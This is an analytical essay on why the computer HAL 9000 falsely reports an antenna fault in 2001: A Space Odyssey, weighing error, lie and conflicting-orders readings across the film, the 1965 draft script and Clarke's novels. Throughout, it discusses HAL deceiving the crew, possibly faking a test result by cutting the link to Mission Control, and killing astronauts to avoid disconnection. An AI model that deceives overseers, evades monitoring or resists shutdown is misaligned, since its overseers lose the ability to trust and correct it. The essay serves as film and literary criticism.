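# HAL's false AE-35 fault report in 2001: A Space Odyssey

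## The fault report and the plan to disconnect HAL in the film

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film that Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released it in April 1968. In the film, a talking computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery on a voyage to Jupiter. About seventy minutes in, HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna will soon fail. The astronauts fetch the part, test it and find nothing wrong. They make a plan to disconnect HAL, but HAL kills four of the crew before the lone survivor disconnects it. No one in the film explains why HAL made the report.

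### Discovery and its crew

The voyage has a hidden purpose, and the audience knows a little more about it than the astronauts do. In the film's second part, scientists on the Moon have dug up the monolith, a black slab that someone buried near the crater Tycho four million years ago. Heywood Floyd, the American official in charge, insists on secrecy, and a false story about an epidemic keeps outsiders away. While Floyd's party is photographing the slab, it emits a piercing radio signal. The film then jumps eighteen months ahead to Discovery, and for the next hour nobody explains what the voyage has to do with the slab.

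Kubrick introduces the crew through a television programme that two of them watch over a meal. Discovery is three weeks into its voyage. It was 80 million miles from Earth during the interview, so each question took seven minutes to arrive. David Bowman commands the mission and Frank Poole is his deputy. The other three men, Hunter, Kimball and Kaminsky, are the survey team and went aboard already in hibernation. Bowman tells the interviewer that this saves food and air.

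HAL is the sixth member of the crew. He operates the ship and watches over the hibernating crew, and the interviewer asks whether so much responsibility ever makes him less confident. HAL replies that no 9000 computer "has ever made a mistake or distorted information", and that the whole series is "foolproof and incapable of error". The fault report will cast doubt on both his accuracy and his honesty. The interviewer thinks he hears pride in HAL's answer. Bowman says that HAL acts as if he had emotions because his programmers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

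The men are used to taking HAL's word. When Poole plays him at chess, HAL announces a forced mate, and Poole looks at the board for a few seconds and resigns. HAL misnames one of the moves, but Poole does not correct him. Filmsite's *2001* points out that HAL, playing black, says "queen to bishop three" when he should say "bishop six", and takes the slip as a hint of errors to come.

### What the AE-35 unit does

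The film explains little about the AE-35 unit beyond a turning diagram of the antenna, which HAL shows on a screen while he reports the fault. In Clarke's novel, the astronauts record a short statement for the press, where, according to SparkNotes, they explain that the unit keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth so that radio messages can pass.

A dish antenna concentrates its signal into a narrow beam, so a transmitter of modest power can reach across the solar system. The antenna must be aimed constantly, because the ship and the Earth are both moving, and accurately, because the Earth is a small target. At 80 million miles, an antenna that is one degree out sends the centre of its beam about 1.4 million miles wide of the Earth, which is 8,000 miles across. In Listen in English's *2001*, a simplified retelling of the novel, the crew can neither send nor receive unless the beam points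 straight at Earth. Real spacecraft have the same constraint. NASA's *Chapter 11*, a primer on onboard systems, gives the accurate pointing of the high-gain antenna as a reason for controlling which way a craft faces.

If the AE-35 unit failed, the ship would presumably lose contact with Earth even though the dish and transmitter still worked. The crew would lose Mission Control's advice, including any second opinion on what HAL tells them. They can replace the unit, but someone has to go outside the ship to do it.

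### A fault within 72 hours

The scene that leads to the report begins as small talk. HAL asks to see Bowman's sketches of the men in hibernation and compliments him on them. He then asks if he may put a personal question, and says he has wondered for some weeks whether Bowman is having second thoughts about the mission. When Bowman asks what he means, HAL finds it hard to define. He says he may be "projecting my own concern about it", and that he has never quite freed himself of the suspicion that something about the mission is odd.

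HAL cites rumours before the launch of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security around the preparations, and the "melodramatic touch" of bringing three men aboard already asleep after four months of separate training. Without revealing his own view, Bowman asks, "You working up your crew psychology report?" HAL says that of course he is, apologises, and admits it is a bit silly. He then says "Just a moment" twice. About eleven seconds after admitting to the report, he announces that he has detected a fault in the AE-35 unit and that it will fail completely within 72 hours.

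HAL is predicting that the unit will fail within 72 hours. Bowman asks whether it is still within its operational limits. HAL says that it is, and that it will stay there until it fails. He calls the 72-hour figure completely reliable. An inspection can hardly refute the prediction, because HAL has told the crew to expect a part that works perfectly today. To prove him wrong, they would have to leave the part in service past the deadline or have someone else make an independent prediction from the ship's data.

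Before acting on HAL's report, Bowman asks for a printed copy and says he wants to go over it with Poole and Mission Control. The controllers approve a plan to replace the unit before it fails, and say they are reviewing the ship's telemetry, the measurements it sends home, in their own simulator. Nearly seven minutes of film then pass without dialogue as Bowman rides out in a pod, a one-man craft with mechanical arms, floats across to the antenna and replaces the unit while Poole watches from the flight deck.

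Back inside, the two men run the unit through a scanner with a map of its circuits on the screen beside them. "I'm damned if I can find anything wrong with it," Bowman says. HAL agrees that it is puzzling and says he doesn't think he has seen anything quite like it. He recommends that they put the unit back in operation and let it fail, because the cause should then be simple to track down. He says they can manage without communication for the short time a replacement will take.

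The proposal is reasonable enough as engineering. Some faults never show up in bench tests, and a technician can learn more from a part that has failed than from one that still works. The proposal also puts HAL's prediction to a clear test. But the crew would have to remove a working replacement, reinstall a part they have been told to distrust, and accept a temporary loss of contact with Earth when it fails.

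Mission Control agrees to the plan, and in the same message tells the astronauts that, according to its preliminary findings, their onboard computer "is in error predicting the fault". The controller repeats the phrase. The finding comes from the twin 9000, a computer of HAL's model at Mission Control. The controller admits that this sounds "rather incredible", says that his colleagues are sceptical themselves, and promises the results of further cross-checks as soon as they have them. The film contains no later message with those results, so the only evidence against HAL is a bench test that found no fault and a provisional disagreement between two computers of the same model.

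HAL says he hopes the two men are not concerned. Bowman asks how he accounts for the discrepancy between himself and the twin. "It can only be attributable to human error," HAL says, adding that this sort of thing has cropped up before and that the cause was always the same. He does not say who made the error or what it was. After his boast in the interview, he has to give some answer of this kind, because two infallible computers cannot draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If neither computer made a mistake, a person must have, perhaps in the data given to the twin. Poole asks twice whether there has ever been a computer error in the 9000 series, even the most insignificant one, and both times HAL answers, "None whatsoever."

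### The conversation in the pod

Bowman thanks HAL, invents some trouble with a transmitter, and asks Poole to come and look at it. They climb into one of the pods and shut the door. HAL turns the pod when Bowman asks him to. *Stanley Kubrick's Film 2001*, from Idyllopus Press, records in its shot-by-shot description that a hand then flips a row of switches inside, and the men order HAL to turn the pod again. When nothing happens, they repeat the order more loudly, then conclude that he cannot hear them. The precaution is sensible, but it tests only whether HAL can hear them, and the pod has a window that faces one of his cameras.

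Poole has a bad feeling about HAL, but Bowman is less sure. Bowman grants that the 9000 series has a perfect record, which Poole says sounds like "famous last words". Bowman adds that HAL himself suggested refitting the unit, the surest way to prove himself wrong. To Bowman, this seems to show HAL's integrity and confidence in his own work. Poole replies, "It would be if he knew he was wrong." If HAL is mistaken without knowing it, his willingness to be tested is no evidence that he will pass. Neither man suggests aloud that HAL might be lying.

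After they agree to go ahead with the test anyway, Poole asks what happens if they put the unit back and it doesn't fail. Bowman says they would be in very serious trouble. Poole says that HAL controls every part of the ship's operation, so if HAL were "proven to be malfunctioning", he thinks they would have to disconnect it. Bowman reluctantly agrees.

The astronauts plan to refit the original unit and wait to see whether it fails. They will disconnect HAL if it keeps working. If it fails, HAL's prediction was right, and nobody has proposed doing anything to him in that case. Summaries that say the astronauts simply decide to switch HAL off omit this condition.

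They also outline how they would disconnect HAL. They would have to cut HAL's "higher brain functions" without disturbing the purely automatic systems that keep the ship going, then continue the mission under the control of a computer on the ground. Poole thinks that would be far safer than letting HAL go on running things. The plan would presumably require the radio link, and therefore a working AE-35 unit, though neither man mentions this. Bowman is worried because no 9000 computer has ever been disconnected and he is not sure what HAL would think about it.

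Kubrick cuts to HAL's red lens, then to a silent close-up of the men's mouths. The camera moves from one to the other as each speaks, showing that HAL is reading their lips. The intermission follows.

### The test that never ran

Poole goes out to put the original unit back. While he is outside his pod, HAL takes control of it and attacks him, and Poole tumbles away from the ship with his air line severed. The unit never goes back into service, so nobody in the film finds out whether it would have failed. Calling HAL's report false therefore means relying on the bench test and the twin 9000, which agree, rather than on the trial that HAL proposed and the astronauts accepted.

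After HAL kills Poole, Bowman asks HAL what happened. HAL says he doesn't have enough information. Bowman takes a second pod to recover the body, leaving his helmet behind, and while he is away HAL kills the three men in hibernation by shutting off their life support. When Bowman returns, HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors. *HAL takes over* (2023), from Université Paris 1, reproduces their exchange for students of English. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it. He says he knows that Bowman and Poole "were planning to disconnect me" because he could see their lips move, but he doesn't mention that they planned to do so only if his fault report proved wrong.

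Bowman enters through the emergency airlock, briefly crossing a vacuum without a helmet, and goes to the compartment that houses HAL's memory. He removes the modules one at a time. HAL asks him to stop and says that he is afraid and can feel his mind going. He also admits that he has made "some very poor decisions recently", without saying which, and promises that his work will be back to normal. Neither of them mentions the AE-35 unit. By the end, HAL is reciting the date he became operational and singing "Daisy", a song his instructor taught him.

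As HAL falls silent, a screen plays a recording that Heywood Floyd made before the launch, for the crew to see once they had reached Jupiter and the sleepers were awake. The audience learns for the first time why the ship is going there: the monolith's one powerful radio emission was aimed at Jupiter. Floyd says that, for security reasons, this has been known on board "only by your HAL 9000 computer". So when HAL earlier asked Bowman about rumours of something dug up on the Moon, he already knew what it was and where it had been found, and he was under orders to keep this from Bowman.

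The recording explains the secrecy but not the false fault report. A 1965 script draft and Clarke's novels do explain the report, but critics still dispute HAL's motive in the released film. In the error reading, HAL sincerely predicted a failure and was mistaken. In the lie reading, he knew the unit was sound and reported a fault for a purpose. In the conflicting-orders reading, the false report was a symptom of the conflict between HAL's design, which was to tell the truth, and his superiors' orders to hide it.

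## The explanation in the 1965 script and Clarke's novels

Kubrick and Clarke's draft screenplay of *2001*, dated 14 December 1965, includes a scene near the end of the Discovery episode in which Simonson, a specialist at Mission Control, tells Bowman why HAL went wrong. He explains that HAL had orders to lie about the mission, that these orders clashed with the rest of his programming, and that he developed something like a neurosis. Clarke kept the idea in his novel, which came out shortly after the film, and returned to it in a sequel. The conflicting-orders reading comes from these texts.

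### Three reports in the draft

In the 1965 draft, the ship is bound for Saturn, the part is an "antenna orientation unit", and the trouble begins with a conversation about pay. Poole complains that the accounting office is still paying him at his old grade, although it has received the promotion papers of the three sleeping men. Bowman has the same problem. They wonder why the two groups trained separately, and Poole repeats a rumour that the sleepers know something about the mission that he and Bowman don't. Bowman suggests asking HAL. Their superiors might conceivably keep something from them, he says, "but they'd never keep anything from Hal".

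HAL dodges at first, saying he can't answer without knowing everything that all of them know. So Poole asks him whether a series of statements are true or false. HAL confirms that they are going to Saturn, that the journey takes 257 days, and that a recovery ship will collect them about five years after they go into hibernation. Poole then asks whether it is true that the mission's only purpose is to continue the space programme and add to general knowledge of the planets. HAL lies and says, "That's true." In the film, nobody asks him this question, and HAL brings up the rumours himself.

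Three months pass without incident. Then, just after Bowman's parents have called to sing "Happy Birthday", HAL reports that the antenna unit will fail within 72 hours. Poole replaces it, checks the old one four times and finds no sign of a coming fault even at 100 per cent overload. Bowman remarks that computers have been known to be wrong, but Poole thinks their test gear is more likely to be at fault. HAL soon reports that the replacement is about to fail as well, and suggests a flaw in the assembly procedure. Bowman changes that unit too. It also passes, and he tells Poole that they have a much more serious problem than a bad part.

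The controller at Mission Control reassures the crew that HAL may still be right, and says that if he makes the same report again, they should leave the unit in place and see whether it fails. Even if HAL is wrong, the controller says, this type of "obsessional error" is "not unknown among the latest generation of HAL 9000 computers". It nearly always concerns a single detail and has never affected a computer's work in other areas. The cause is uncertain but may be "over-programming", and the controller compares it to neurotic behaviour in people. Mission Control therefore knows in the draft that the 9000 series makes mistakes, but HAL tells Bowman in the next scene that he is "incapable of being wrong".

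As Bowman turns to leave, HAL predicts a third failure within 48 hours. Bowman tells Mission Control that he and Poole will wait, and that if the unit keeps working, they think it advisable to disconnect the computer and let Earth run the ship. HAL can hear him dictate the message. The sound and picture fade just as the controller's reply reaches a feasibility study of the transfer. HAL announces that the unit has failed, and the display shows the Earth drifting off centre. "Hal was right all the time," Poole says. Bowman apologises, and HAL says he certainly wouldn't want to be disconnected, even temporarily.

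### Why the failure proves nothing

The astronauts have carried out the test that Mission Control recommended, but they shouldn't have accepted its result, because the fault could lie with HAL instead of the AE-35 unit. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke explains that motors keep the dish pointed at Earth and that the central computer controls them through the AE-35 unit, which he compares to a nerve centre that passes the brain's instructions to a limb. If HAL gives the motors a bad command, the dish swings away and the link drops, just as if the unit had broken.

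An outcome is good evidence for a prediction only if it would be unlikely when the prediction is wrong. If HAL had no control over the antenna, a failure within 48 hours would be strong evidence that he was right. The spare units in the novel have a life expectancy of twenty years, so at a steady failure rate the chance of one failing in any given two days is about one in 3,650. But HAL can move the dish himself, and the astronauts gave him a reason to want a failure when they said they would disconnect him if the unit kept working. The link may then be almost as likely to drop with a sound unit as with a faulty one, in which case the crew can learn almost nothing from the test.

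This also applies to the film, where HAL himself proposes the test. He runs the whole ship, so he could presumably have made his prediction come true. Anyone who thinks HAL is a careful liar therefore has to explain why he kills Poole, who was on his way to refit the unit. It would have been safer to let Poole finish the job and then fake the failure.

It would be better to test the failed unit on the bench, where HAL has no control over it. The astronauts in the novel plan to do this, and Poole promises Bowman that he will have the unit on the bench in twenty minutes. He pulls it from its slot and remarks that it "still looks perfectly O.K. to me". A moment later the pod, which he has left under HAL's control, runs him down.

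Clarke plants other clues. When Bowman tries to aim the dish by hand, it bucks as if "a spurious control signal" were throwing it off. After disconnecting HAL, he works briefly on the antenna mounting, and the dish then holds steady on the Earth, with "no dissenting impulses now". He may have fitted another unit then, so the recovery alone doesn't prove that HAL was responsible, but the wording leaves little doubt that Clarke meant him to be. Machine Vision UiB, a research database at the University of Bergen, also says that HAL broke the connection. Its entry says the crew seriously suspect him from that moment, whereas in the novel they apologise to him.

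### Simonson's diagnosis

In the draft, Bowman hears the explanation only after he has disconnected HAL and repaired the antenna. Simonson has reviewed the monitor tapes and traces the trouble to the day Poole questioned HAL about the mission. He plays Bowman the exchange and tells him HAL was lying. Programmers had instructed HAL to lie about this one subject for security reasons, and Kaminsky, the mission commander, was to reveal the truth when he woke. HAL had "the usual reinforced truth programming" on everything else.

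From there on Simonson is guessing, and he calls his account "very speculative". He believes that HAL's truth programming gradually came into conflict with the instruction to lie, and that HAL developed, "for want of a better description, neurotic symptoms". He finds it easy to suppose that the symptoms would centre on the link with Earth, because HAL "may have blamed us for his incompatible programming". The final trigger was the possibility of disconnection. HAL had never known unconsciousness, so disconnection must have seemed to him equivalent to death, and he took whatever steps he thought would protect him from his "human tormentors". Simonson says "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," and doesn't think they can blame HAL too much.

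That description is fair, because the tapes show that HAL lied about the mission but not that the lie led to the antenna reports. The controller's earlier message gives a reason to doubt that it did. If other 9000s have made obsessional errors about single details, and nobody suggests that they were all keeping state secrets, then HAL might have made his without keeping one. Simonson doesn't discuss this.

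The dates typed on the pages may explain why the symptom and its cause match only loosely. The message about obsessional error is dated 1 December, Simonson's speech 13 December and Poole's questions to HAL 14 December. Kubrick and Clarke may have come up with the symptom before they settled on a cause, though a date could just mark the latest revision of a page.

### HAL's mind in the novel

HAL makes two reports in the novel. In chapter 21 he says that he is having difficulty maintaining contact with Earth and that the AE-35 unit may fail within 72 hours. He adds that the trouble is intermittent and that he can't localise it. The unit passes a test at 200 per cent overload. Mission Control then reports that both of its own 9000s suspect an error in HAL's prediction, and warns that it may have to disconnect him temporarily to analyse his program. HAL makes no comment. Poole lowers his voice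 to break the news to Bowman as "a slight case of hypochondria", although both men know that HAL can hear every word.

HAL next reports that the replacement will fail within 24 hours. Bowman asks whether something is bothering him. After an unusual delay, HAL answers that the fault is in the antenna system or in the men's test procedures. A little later he says that he is incapable of making an error. Simonson, now the chief programmer, appears on the screen himself. He says that the trouble is in HAL's prediction circuits and indicates "a programming conflict", and he tells the astronauts to disconnect HAL. He is about to read out the steps when contact breaks.

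In both the draft and the novel, HAL makes his first false report before anyone has mentioned disconnecting him. Fear of disconnection may explain the break in contact and the killings, but it can't have caused that report, so the conflict over the secret must be the sole cause.

Chapter 27 describes HAL's state of mind. Concealing the truth has given him a sense of wrongness that in a human would be called guilt, and he has been brooding over the secret for a hundred million miles. He has begun to make mistakes but, like a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms, he would deny it. Mission Control monitors his performance over the link with Earth, which has become "the voice of a conscience he could no longer fully obey". HAL would never admit, "even to himself", that he would try to cut the link on purpose.

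Strictly, that remark is about breaking the link, while the word for HAL's recent lapses is "mistakes". But the false predictions concern the same link, and they supply an innocent cause when it does go dead. The report in the novel therefore serves a wish of HAL's, so it isn't a plain mistake. It isn't a conscious lie either, if he hides the wish from himself. People do something similar when they keep forgetting appointments with a dentist they are afraid of and sincerely blame their diaries. A computer in that state could vouch for his own accuracy in good faith, and if asked whether anything was bothering him, he would give an honest but useless answer.

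In the 1965 script, Simonson can only speculate about HAL's motives, but the novel's narrator reports them as fact, which settles much of the question within the novel.

### The Hofstadter-Moebius loop

In Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), a second expedition travels to Discovery with Heywood Floyd and Dr Chandra, HAL's creator, on board. Floyd sends home a diagnosis of HAL, which Olivares Rivera's *HAL, A Prompt* quotes at length. The President had ordered complete secrecy about the monolith. HAL needed to know the mission's objectives in case he had to complete it without a crew, but he was not permitted to reveal them to Bowman or Poole. This conflicted with the purpose he was designed for, "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment". HAL developed a psychosis, which Floyd calls schizophrenia. In technical terms, he was trapped in a "Hofstadter-Moebius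 loop".

Clarke invented the term "Hofstadter-Moebius loop." A Moebius strip is a band with a half twist, so an ant walking along it reaches the opposite face without crossing an edge. Olivares Rivera takes "Hofstadter" to be the physicist Robert Hofstadter, but his son Douglas seems a likelier candidate, since he had published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about self-referential loops, in 1979. Olivares Rivera compares HAL's condition to a pragmatic paradox, in which someone receives contradictory commands. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, uses the term for AI systems under contradictory directives.

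In the second novel, Floyd is blunter about the antenna than Clarke had been in 1968. He says that HAL tried to break the radio link, first by reporting a fault that didn't exist, and that this involved him in a direct lie, which must have made his psychosis worse. In the first novel, HAL could not admit to himself what he was doing. The conflicting-orders reading is therefore compatible with the lie reading, since it proposes a cause for the false report without settling whether HAL knew the report was false.

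In Peter Hyams's 1984 film of the sequel, the contradictory orders came from the National Security Council at the White House and made HAL "paranoid", according to the University of Southern California's page on *2001*. Chandra protests that HAL was "told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and doesn't know how to. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 1965 draft, in which HAL lies to Poole and then says he hopes he has been of some help.

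### What the conflict explains

The idea of a conflict makes sense of two otherwise odd details. Of the eight thousand subsystems Discovery has in the novel, HAL reports a fault in the one that keeps him in touch with the people who gave him the order and who check his work. He also flatly denies any error, as someone who can't see his own symptoms might.

It is much less clear how a conflict leads to this particular false report. Mind Matters (2026), a news site about artificial intelligence, objects that a programming loop doesn't explain why HAL would decide to kill the crew, though its reviewer still prefers the loop to the guilty conscience of the first novel. The same objection applies to the false report about the antenna. A program with two incompatible instructions might stop, or obey one and ignore the other, but a loop doesn't explain why it would predict that a working component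 will fail in three days. Simonson and Clarke explain the prediction by treating HAL as a patient with resentments and a conscience, so their explanation is mainly psychological, and the programming only triggers the problem.

HAL's conflicting orders make the murders easier to understand than the fault report. He is keeping a secret from Bowman and Poole that Mission Control already knows. Cutting the link with Earth would free him from being watched, but he would still have to deceive the two men every day. Killing them would end the need to deceive, and Clarke writes that HAL meant to "remove the source of his frustrations".

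### What Kubrick cut

The Kubrick archive in London holds evidence of another attempt to explain HAL. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft script in which a second HAL speaks while Bowman is disconnecting the first. The second HAL introduces himself as "Hal's friend" and tells Bowman to pay no attention to the first, which has become "dangerously unreliable". According to the archive's description, the second computer was meant to explain the first one's behaviour. The surviving lines don't explain it or mention the antenna. The "neurotic" diagnosis comes from the separate draft of December 1965. The archive's catalogue lists four copies of a draft of *2001* with the same layout, in four lettered sections with a narrator and a voyage to Saturn.

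Kubrick's letters show that he thought of HAL as psychotic while he was making the film. Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* takes its title from a memo he sent on 22 September 1965 to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company. Robertson's *Kubrick asks if IBM knew HAL was psychotic* quotes a letter to Caras of 31 August 1966, in which Kubrick asked whether IBM, which had advised on the production, knew that a "psychotic computer" was one of the story's main themes. The phrase was Kubrick's, though it is sometimes taken for a complaint by IBM. Gizmodo's *Dear IBM, Your Computer's Psychotic* reports Caras's answer that IBM had no objection as long as nobody associated it with the "equipment failure". The Register, in its 2018 article on *2001*, also found letters in the archive showing that IBM didn't want its initials on the malfunctioning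 equipment.

The word "psychotic" suggests that Kubrick still thought of HAL as ill rather than merely inaccurate eight months after the draft. But it is one word in a business letter, and it doesn't show whether HAL believed his report about the antenna.

There is dispute over how much the script and novels can settle about the finished film. One reason to consult them is that Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, finds it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the film's narrative alone. The novel is also closer to the film than most tie-in books are. In a note to the sequel, Clarke recalls that the two projects developed together, with feedback in both directions, and that he sometimes revised his manuscript after watching footage based on an earlier version of the story. The secret order also remains in the film, in Floyd's recording.

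But Kubrick changed the parts of the draft that bear on this explanation. In the film, HAL makes one fault report instead of two or three, the antenna never fails, and HAL never lies directly about the mission's purpose. Kubrick also cut Simonson's explanation but kept Floyd's briefing, which comes immediately after it in the draft. He may have thought the audience could work out the explanation, or he may have stopped believing it. When an interviewer later asked him about HAL's breakdown, Kubrick attributed it to HAL's inability to accept evidence that he was fallible.

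## Error or lie: what the finished film supports

In an interview published in *The Film Director as Superstar* (1970), the critic Joseph Gelmis asks Kubrick why the computer is more emotional than the human beings. Kubrick says HAL collapsed emotionally because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He adds that a machine that is cleverer than people and can learn from experience could have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did.

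Kubrick's word "fallibility" is good evidence for the error reading, because someone who invents a fault is dishonest rather than fallible. If Kubrick had thought of the report as a lie, he would more naturally have said that HAL was afraid of being found out.

But there was no evidence against HAL until the astronauts put the unit through the scanner, after he had already made the report. Kubrick's remark therefore explains why HAL took the mistake so badly, but not why he made it. A viewer can accept both the remark and the conflicting-orders reading, though The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* presents them as alternatives. The strain of keeping the secret might have caused the mistake, and HAL might then have broken down because he couldn't admit it.

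Kubrick doesn't mention the secret orders in his interview with Gelmis. That is weak evidence that he had dropped the idea, since the question was about HAL's emotions and he discussed the breakdown in only a few sentences.

### Whether HAL could make a mistake

HAL says he can't be wrong. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1997 collection *HAL's Legacy*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) points out that HAL is supposed to be a "heuristically programmed" computer, and says that calling such a machine infallible "verges on self-contradiction". A heuristic is a rule that shortens a search by taking a risk. In chess, a player with about thirty moves to choose from at each turn faces some 590 trillion sequences only ten moves deep, counting both sides' moves. A program can't examine them all, so it drops the lines that look unpromising, and occasionally one of those is the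 line that mattered. Dennett considers the claim of infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story.

Dennett supports this with the mathematician Alan Turing's remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He dates it to 1946, but Turing made it in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, the date that Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* gives.

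Turing discusses a different obstacle in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. He cites the result that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. Turing suggests letting it give an occasional wrong answer instead, since human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods. On this view, a machine can avoid error by giving no answer when it isn't sure. HAL instead predicts that the AE-35 unit will fail within 72 hours and calls the figure completely reliable.

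HAL's forecast is about how a physical part will behave, so a bad sensor could also make it wrong, even if his reasoning were perfect.

HAL tells the television interviewer that the 9000s are incapable of error "by any practical definition of the words". Dennett says this qualification "restores sanity", because a computer can be extremely reliable without being foolproof. A perfect record can't establish more than that. If the 9000s had made a thousand independent predictions without a mistake, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident only that their error rate was below about three in a thousand. HAL ignores the qualification when he says that his disagreement with the twin 9000 can only be due to human error. His record might make human error the more likely cause, but it can't rule out computer error.

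So HAL could simply have been wrong. The timing counts against this reading, because it would have to be a coincidence that HAL announces the fault right after an awkward conversation about the mission's secrecy. In the 1965 draft, three months pass between HAL's lie about the mission and his first report of a fault. Kubrick reduced the interval to about eleven seconds. He may just have been saving time, but a director who wanted an unrelated malfunction could have put it almost anywhere else. The Take mentions that some viewers use the timing to support the conflicting-orders reading, but it supports the lie reading about equally well.

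### Lying to change the subject

Szczerbakiewicz argues that the report is "not an error but a desperate maneuver". In this reading, HAL is lonely with his secret, and when he asks Bowman about second thoughts, he is admitting to his own. Szczerbakiewicz calls this "essentially a plea for a conspiracy alliance". HAL has then said too much, so he invents a fault to distract from the admission.

Several details in the scene support this. HAL says that he may be projecting his own concern. He says "Just a moment" twice, as a person might while trying to think of something. If the aim is to end the conversation, it works, because Bowman never brings up the rumours again.

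In a related account, Ford and Hayes's *What's Wrong With Hal?* (1997) has Bowman catching HAL in a small lie, and the suspicion that follows eventually drives HAL into psychosis. The lie is presumably HAL's claim that he was working on a crew psychology report. If HAL thought Bowman had seen through it, he had a reason to change the subject quickly. But Bowman suggested the psychology report himself and HAL only had to agree, so HAL already had an excuse before he mentioned the antenna.

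The choice of lie is also strange. HAL could have interrupted with any routine message about the ship, but he chose a prediction that Mission Control could check, about a part that someone had to go outside to replace. A frightened person might blurt out something that rash. It is harder to believe that a computer with eleven seconds to think would do so, although HAL is also frightened in Szczerbakiewicz's interpretation.

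The events after the bench test count more heavily against the diversion motive. By then Bowman has fitted a new unit and the conversation is long over. HAL could have advised the men to keep the new unit in service and store the old one, and nobody would have learned whether his prediction was right. Instead he suggests putting the old unit back to see whether it fails. He does this before Mission Control has reported any error, so nobody is pressing him to prove himself. If he had lied only to change the subject, he would have had no reason to propose this test.

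Szczerbakiewicz also describes HAL as beginning to "hallucinate" at the moment of the report, borrowing the current term for AI systems that confidently state falsehoods. This conflicts with his argument that the report is a manoeuvre, because a hallucinating HAL would believe in the fault. Szczerbakiewicz may mean that HAL deceives himself as well as Bowman, in which case his reading is close to the one in Clarke's first Odyssey novel. Dennett allows for this when he writes that a mind able to think about its own thoughts can deceive itself as well as others.

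### Cutting off Earth

Another possible motive is that HAL wanted to break contact with Mission Control. Heywood Floyd says so in Clarke's *2010*, and the idea also fits the film, because the part HAL reports as faulty keeps the antenna pointed at Earth.

This motive explains the experiment much better. If HAL planned to fake the failure by turning the dish away from Earth, the crew would accept the loss of contact as the expected result and think better of him for predicting it.

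But if HAL meant to cut contact with Earth, his original report was an odd way to begin. It gives Mission Control up to three days' notice of a break in communications, and it leads Bowman to replace the unit while the link is still working. Since HAL runs the ship, he could presumably have turned the dish away without telling anyone and reported the fault afterwards. Instead, the link stays up long enough for Mission Control to tell the astronauts that their computer is wrong, and nobody in the film reports losing contact.

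### Getting the astronauts outside

In the most sinister version of the lie reading, HAL invented the fault to get the astronauts out of the ship and kill them. *Why HAL-9000 Intended to Kill All Astronauts Aboard Discovery*, a web essay, comes closest to this. It says HAL lures Poole into space, but only after the astronauts have decided to disconnect HAL, so even there the lure doesn't explain the original report. The Mind Matters review of *2001* also says HAL sends Poole out by telling the crew about another problem outside, but HAL reports no such problem in the film. Poole goes out to refit the old unit, which HAL had proposed before the men talked in the pod and which Mission Control had approved.

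If HAL had reported the fault to lure someone outside and kill him, he could have killed Bowman on the first spacewalk. Bowman leaves his pod and floats to the antenna, just as Poole does later, and HAL lets him finish the job and return. Poole was watching from the flight deck, but that probably isn't why HAL waited, since he later attacks Poole while Bowman is aboard.

One contributor to the Straight Dope forum thread *HAL 9000 Playing Chess in 2001* explains the difference by supposing there are two HALs. In this account, the good one is in charge during the first spacewalk, while the bad one, formed around the secret orders, makes the false report and takes over after the pod scene. Kubrick did once try out a scene with a second HAL, but nothing in the released film suggests a second personality. A simpler explanation is that HAL learned something between the two spacewalks.

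HAL learned by reading the men's lips that they might disconnect him. He gives this as his reason when he refuses to let Bowman back in, and the film offers no clear earlier motive for murder. The strongest possible one is the secret he was keeping, because killing the two men would have spared him from deceiving them. He might also have suspected that Bowman was losing faith in the mission, since he asked Bowman about second thoughts just before reporting the fault. But Bowman had expressed no doubts, and HAL had kept the secret for weeks without hurting anyone.

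### Killing Poole before the test

The murder is also hard to explain under the error reading. If HAL sincerely believes that the old unit is about to fail, he should expect Poole to refit it, the unit to fail, and the astronauts to leave him connected, since he knows from the conversation in the pod that they will disconnect him only if the unit keeps working. If he is as sure of his prediction as he says, he has no reason to stop the test by killing Poole.

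Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL can't accept that he is fallible. HAL may still have begun to suspect it, and he might kill Poole to avoid finding out. Or he may have been fairly confident that he was right, but if he thought disconnection would ruin the mission, even a one per cent chance of it might have seemed too high. Either way, he no longer has the complete confidence he claims.

If HAL lied deliberately, he had less reason to kill Poole, since he could have let Poole refit the unit and then faked its failure by turning the antenna dish away from Earth. That would have made his prediction look correct, at least until the astronauts tested the unit again, and cut off the computer on Earth that they wanted to use in his place.

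The Mind Matters review suggests that HAL kills Poole to hide his lie about the unit. It attributes this motive to Clarke's novel, but HAL's main reasons there are the threat of disconnection and the strain of keeping the secret. The motive is somewhat plausible in the film, since killing Poole does stop the test, but it requires HAL to have lied, proposed the test himself, and then panicked when the crew agreed to it. HAL is therefore behaving irrationally by the time of the murder whether he lied or made an error, so the murder is poor evidence of whether he believed his report.

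### The chess game

Some viewers look for an earlier clue in HAL's chess game with Poole. Bill Wall's chess article on *2001* traces the position to a 1910 game between Roesch and Schlage in Hamburg. HAL says Poole has missed something and announces "queen to bishop three, bishop takes queen, knight takes bishop, mate".

In descriptive notation, which HAL uses, each player numbers the rows from their own side of the board. HAL's queen lands on the third row from Poole's side, which is the sixth from HAL's, so the square is "bishop six" for him. He also talks as if Poole had to take the queen. *Franck Poole vs HAL 9000*, an article on Chess.com, notes that Poole could hold out for a couple more moves by bringing his queen across the board. Poole would still lose, so HAL is right about the result, though he is careless in describing the moves.

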